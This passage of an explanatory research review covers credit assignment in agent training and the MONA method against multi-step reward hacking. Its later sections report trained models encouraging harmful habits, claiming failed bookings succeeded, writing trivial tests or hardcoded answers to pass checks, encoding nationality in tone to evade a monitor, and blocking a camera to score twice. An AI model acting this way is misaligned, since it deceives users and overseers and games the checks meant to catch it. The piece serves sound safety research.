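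In one example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it had already seen. The turn gets 0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, so its credit is −0.1. A single verdict of "good" or "bad" would leave out either the mistake or the progress.

Because the judge's credits differ between turns, the model can learn from a group in which every run failed. If the group's average is 0.3, a turn with a credit of 0.5 gets +0.2 instead of the 0 that GRPO would give it.

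Zhong and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. An AppWorld scenario is a set of related tasks, and the agent completes it only if it solves all of them. The models had not trained on the kind of task in PinchBench.

| Test | GRPO, 4B model | ProCAP, 4B | GRPO, 9B model | ProCAP, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld tasks | 49.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 |
| AppWorld scenarios | 29.7 | 37.9 | 42.6 | 59.0 |
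| ClawGym | 55.7 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 66.1 |
| PinchBench | 50.2 | 55.0 | 54.2 | 61.7 |

The smaller model's gain on AppWorld tasks is 12 tasks out of 585, which could be chance. The larger model's gain on scenarios is too large to be chance. On PinchBench, GRPO left both models slightly worse than before training, while ProCAP improved them.

Feedback on individual turns does not always improve results. Zhong and colleagues also tested TRIAGE, in which a judge assigns each turn a single role, and G2PO, which assigns values to situations that several runs share. With the smaller model, both scored lower than plain GRPO on average across the tests. With the larger model, TRIAGE scored nine points higher than GRPO on AppWorld tasks but four points lower on ClawGym.

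Results also depended heavily on the judge's input. When Zhong and colleagues also included the next five turns, the smaller model completed 29.2% of AppWorld scenarios, slightly fewer than with GRPO. When they left out the agent's reasoning, including later turns helped instead. The judge's labels matched another AI system's 74% of the time, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare them with human labels on that sample.

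Using a judge also changes the goal of training, whereas an accurate critic leaves the best policy unchanged because it estimates the final reward. Turns that the judge labels as progress earn credit even if they contribute nothing to the result, so the model partly learns to produce turns that get this label. Bandit designers took the same risk when they chose short-term proxies for long-term outcomes. The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the labels were a reasonable proxy here.

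### Where finer credit helps and where it does not

Single-answer training fits the bandit description exactly, can repeat any prompt, and needs no simulated apps or search engines. Comparing answers within groups is then guaranteed to converge, without the need to train a critic. Some researchers also prefer one-step training for safety, because it limits what an agent has reason to influence.

Shared credit can hold up on longer tasks too. Cheng and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several algorithms, and GRPO beat PPO on most of the tasks:

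| Task | GRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths problems | 83.3 | 78.1 |
| Questions that need several searches | 59.4 | 56.7 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| The same in unfamiliar rooms | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| Online shopping | 44.2 | 46.0 |

The numbers are percentages of tasks solved. PPO gives each token its own credit, but that credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. The other experiments also gave mixed results. PPO beat GRPO on AppWorld with one of Hu and colleagues' models and lost with the other, and in Ren and colleagues' tests it did far better on automation but worse on GAIA and HLE with the smaller model. *T2SPO* (2026) draws the same contrast between GRPO's single number and PPO's varying credit, and treats credit for each step as an addition to GRPO.

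The largest measured gains come from tasks that require many dependent actions, all of them correct, such as automation and complete AppWorld scenarios. Gains are small on expert-level questions, where a small model may lack the knowledge, and on tasks that plain methods already solve most of the time. The sizes of the gains are not comparable between papers because the models, training lengths and versions of GRPO differ. All the models had at most 30 billion parameters, and nobody has published such a comparison for much larger commercial models.

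More feedback also takes more computation. ProCAP's judge reads every turn of 128 runs for each training step, which is 2,560 turns if each run has 20 turns. The theory of trajectory feedback suggests that an agent can eventually work out the value of its steps from each run's total reward alone, so the extra computation speeds up learning but doesn't improve the final policy.

Pernot and Retault propose a way to decide in advance whether to train with a critic that assigns credit to each turn. A developer could let an untrained agent attempt some tasks, return to various turns, try different actions and see how often the result changes. If most turns matter, GRPO should do about as well as a method with a critic, however long the task is. If only a few matter, turn-level credit is more useful, provided the critic is accurate enough. Pernot and Retault have not yet measured decision density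 (the share of turns that matter) in a language agent, and the test needs tasks in which the agent can go back and try again.

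## What a longer view gives an agent reason to influence

Crediting an action with later rewards can speed up learning, but it also gives an agent a reason to influence people. The agent gains whenever it changes later situations in a way that makes rewards easier to earn, whether or not the change is good for the person involved. It would gain nothing from such changes if each action were credited only with its own reward.

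Suppose a news app shows a reader one article a day for ten days, and the reward is a click. The reader clicks on a balanced article 50% of the time and on an inflammatory one 40% of the time. But one inflammatory article changes the reader's taste, and from then on they click on inflammatory articles 90% of the time. A greedy app shows balanced articles and gets 5 clicks on average. A planning app starts with an inflammatory article, keeps showing them, and gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 clicks on average.

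Suppose a tutoring app's reward is the student's rating of each reply. Giving the answer earns 0.5 and explaining the method earns 0.4, but a student who has heard one explanation rates later ones 0.9. These numbers are the same as before, so a planning algorithm learns to explain for the same reason that it learns to inflame, and the reward does not distinguish teaching from manipulation.

A greedy app can still change its readers by accident. If the news app explores by picking one of the two articles at random 5% of the time, about 22% of its readers will have seen an inflammatory article after ten days. It will then keep showing them such articles, because they now click on those most. Removing the app's incentive to change people therefore does not guarantee that it won't change them.

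### How an outer loop restores the incentive

Designers can unintentionally bring the incentive back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents simple tests in which a learner can do better either by solving its task or by making later tasks easier.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. An ordinary learner does not learn to do this, because each update only reduces the error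 in the current round.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners now often used the trick, even though the error measure and their own update rule had not changed. The selection step compares learners after several rounds, and by then a learner that has predicted above 0.5 has an easier task and scores better.

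The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating increases the reward in the next. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 should always defect, but some agents trained with an outer loop or with Q-learning learned to cooperate. So setting γ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

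In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues also tried to prevent this kind of effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it never benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

A company that compares several bandit algorithms and keeps the one with the most active users after a month runs an outer loop of this kind. Adding predictions of later engagement to a bandit's reward, as Pinterest does in its ranking, restores the incentive more directly, because the reward for showing an item then depends on what the user is predicted to do afterwards.

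*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) presents a method for predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. The method compares the predicted preferences with two reference points: the preferences users started with and those they would develop under random recommendations. Training can then penalise the recommender for moving preferences too far from these. In simulations, users' preferences stayed much closer to the reference points when recommenders were trained with the penalty. The method needs a model of how people choose, and no one can check its estimates against users' true preferences because these can't be observed.

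### Language models trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can influence its user far more directly than a ranking of articles can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the test conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

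| Setting | Exchanges per conversation | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Encourage harmful habits in users who want approval |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with extreme views |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Say that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user tries it and rates later replies higher |

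Only the last setting clearly involves changing the user to earn more reward later. Williams and colleagues built that reward in deliberately by having simulated users enjoy the harmful act, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The first two settings have a single exchange, so a model can learn to exploit users there without any credit for long-term reward. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest.

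Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten exchanges. This training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two exchanges. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, but their experiments do not show this.

Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all.

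Simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flatter and agree with a chatbot more than it does with them, whereas real people do so less than the chatbot. In conversations with real people, sycophancy from either the person or the chatbot led to more from the other, but chatbots became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. Developers still have a reason to train on simulated ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that having simulated users rate each reply gave as useful a reward for multi-turn training as using a separate judge, with less than half the computation.

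In a study at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, and used the prediction as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the number of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to add affectionate goodbyes, because users often give a heart as they leave.

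This chatbot was rewarded for each reply separately, so its goodbyes exploited the reward without any planning. Rewarding a chatbot for the length of the whole conversation could encourage worse behavior, such as expressing romantic interest. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after either side sent a message expressing romantic interest. This is a correlation, and people who want long conversations may also be more likely to send such messages.

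Crediting an agent for later outcomes can also help users. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) scores a supportive reply by how much a simulated user's state improves over the following turns, because comfort or advice may take time to have an effect. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a method that learns at several time scales gave the highest satisfaction over five-turn conversations with both simulated children and simulated experts, while each competing method suited only one group.

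A longer horizon also does not stop an agent from exploiting the scoring system within single replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained on whole conversations exploited the scoring system with the same repetitive patterns as one trained on single replies.

### MONA: one-step credit with an overseer's foresight

A designer who wants useful long-term behaviour without the incentive to manipulate can take the foresight from somewhere else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected value of the next state to an action's reward, MONA adds a judgement by an overseer, who may be a person or another model. It favours the action with the highest

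r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be, without seeing what follows. Suppose an editor gives inflammatory articles an approval of −0.3 and a teacher gives explanations +0.3. The inflammatory article then scores 0.1, below the balanced article's 0.5, and the explanation scores 0.7, above the bare answer's 0.5. The approval therefore distinguishes two cases that the planning algorithm treated the same.

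Farquhar and colleagues used a criterion from causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to what the agent is trained to maximise. Under MONA, no such path passes through later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer, because a path does pass through the overseer's approval.

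Farquhar and colleagues target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that would not work alone. They compared two methods in three environments. In the first two environments, both methods received identical rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

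In a loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model summarised an application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right label and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored almost perfectly. The model trained with MONA scored close to 70%, the best possible without nationality.

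In the Camera Dropbox environment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid is supposed to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. In data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent given ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and succeeded in 99.9%.

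The last result is the least surprising, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. The first two results are stronger evidence, because in those cases the overseer checked only a narrow part of the work.

### What the method gives up

MONA gives up some reward by design. In the loan task, a decision earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not. A model that relies on cash flow averages 0.4, and one that uses nationality can reach 1, but nobody wanted the model to earn that extra reward. In other tasks, the agent would also miss good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a mistake.

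How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer's estimates match the value of the best policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent is optimal. If they match the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that ranking by an estimate of Q gives a recommender one step of policy improvement. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and developed it for much more capable ones, whose tricks people might not notice.

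A later test suggests that good approval is hard to learn. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat, so this result is still weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

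### How long is one step?

MONA removes the incentive to plan across steps, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, says that training a chatbot on single replies already resembles MONA. Yet training on single replies was enough to produce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. If a step is an hour of work by a coding agent, the agent could carry out a long plan within it.

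Lindner replies that designers should choose the longest step in which they are confident the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they could not undo. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. He argues that a single step leaves fewer ways to mislead an overseer, so people can catch and correct cheating within it more easily. Such cheating occurred in the programming task, where the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to every test, and a penalty on long programs discouraged it.

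That reply is weaker for very capable agents, which could do a lot of damage in a short step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the safe length for such agents may be very short and that nobody knows how short. Assigning credit across a few steps is a compromise, but in Camera Dropbox a longer horizon made cheating more common. It also helped the agent do the task when approval was noisy.

### How far can the overseer see?

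Rewarding an agent for an overseer's approval can also make future consequences part of its incentives. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer who imagines where an action will lead, and likes the imagined result, may reward the first step of a harmful plan. Filan develops this argument, locating the danger in an overseer who foresees the plan's payoff but misses the trick. An overseer who does not foresee the payoff will not reward the plan, and one who sees both will reject it.

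Lindner agrees that this can happen, for example if the approval comes from a prediction market whose traders spot that a plan will score well. He thinks it is unlikely when a person judges the action, because the early steps of a trick usually look odd or pointless.

One of the loan experiments supports the worry. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary, so it reflected outcomes instead of a judgement. The agent learned to signal nationality through tone again, and the frozen copy responded to it. The more the approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe:

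1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

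They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one.

Even good approval does not remove goals that an agent already has. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede in *MONA*, their blog post about the paper, that an agent could reason its way to a step that commits its later selves to a harmful plan, although the training gives it no incentive to. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest another gap, which arises if a developer trains several agents with MONA and keeps the one with the best results after a month of real use. That choice depends on outcomes that the training was designed to ignore.
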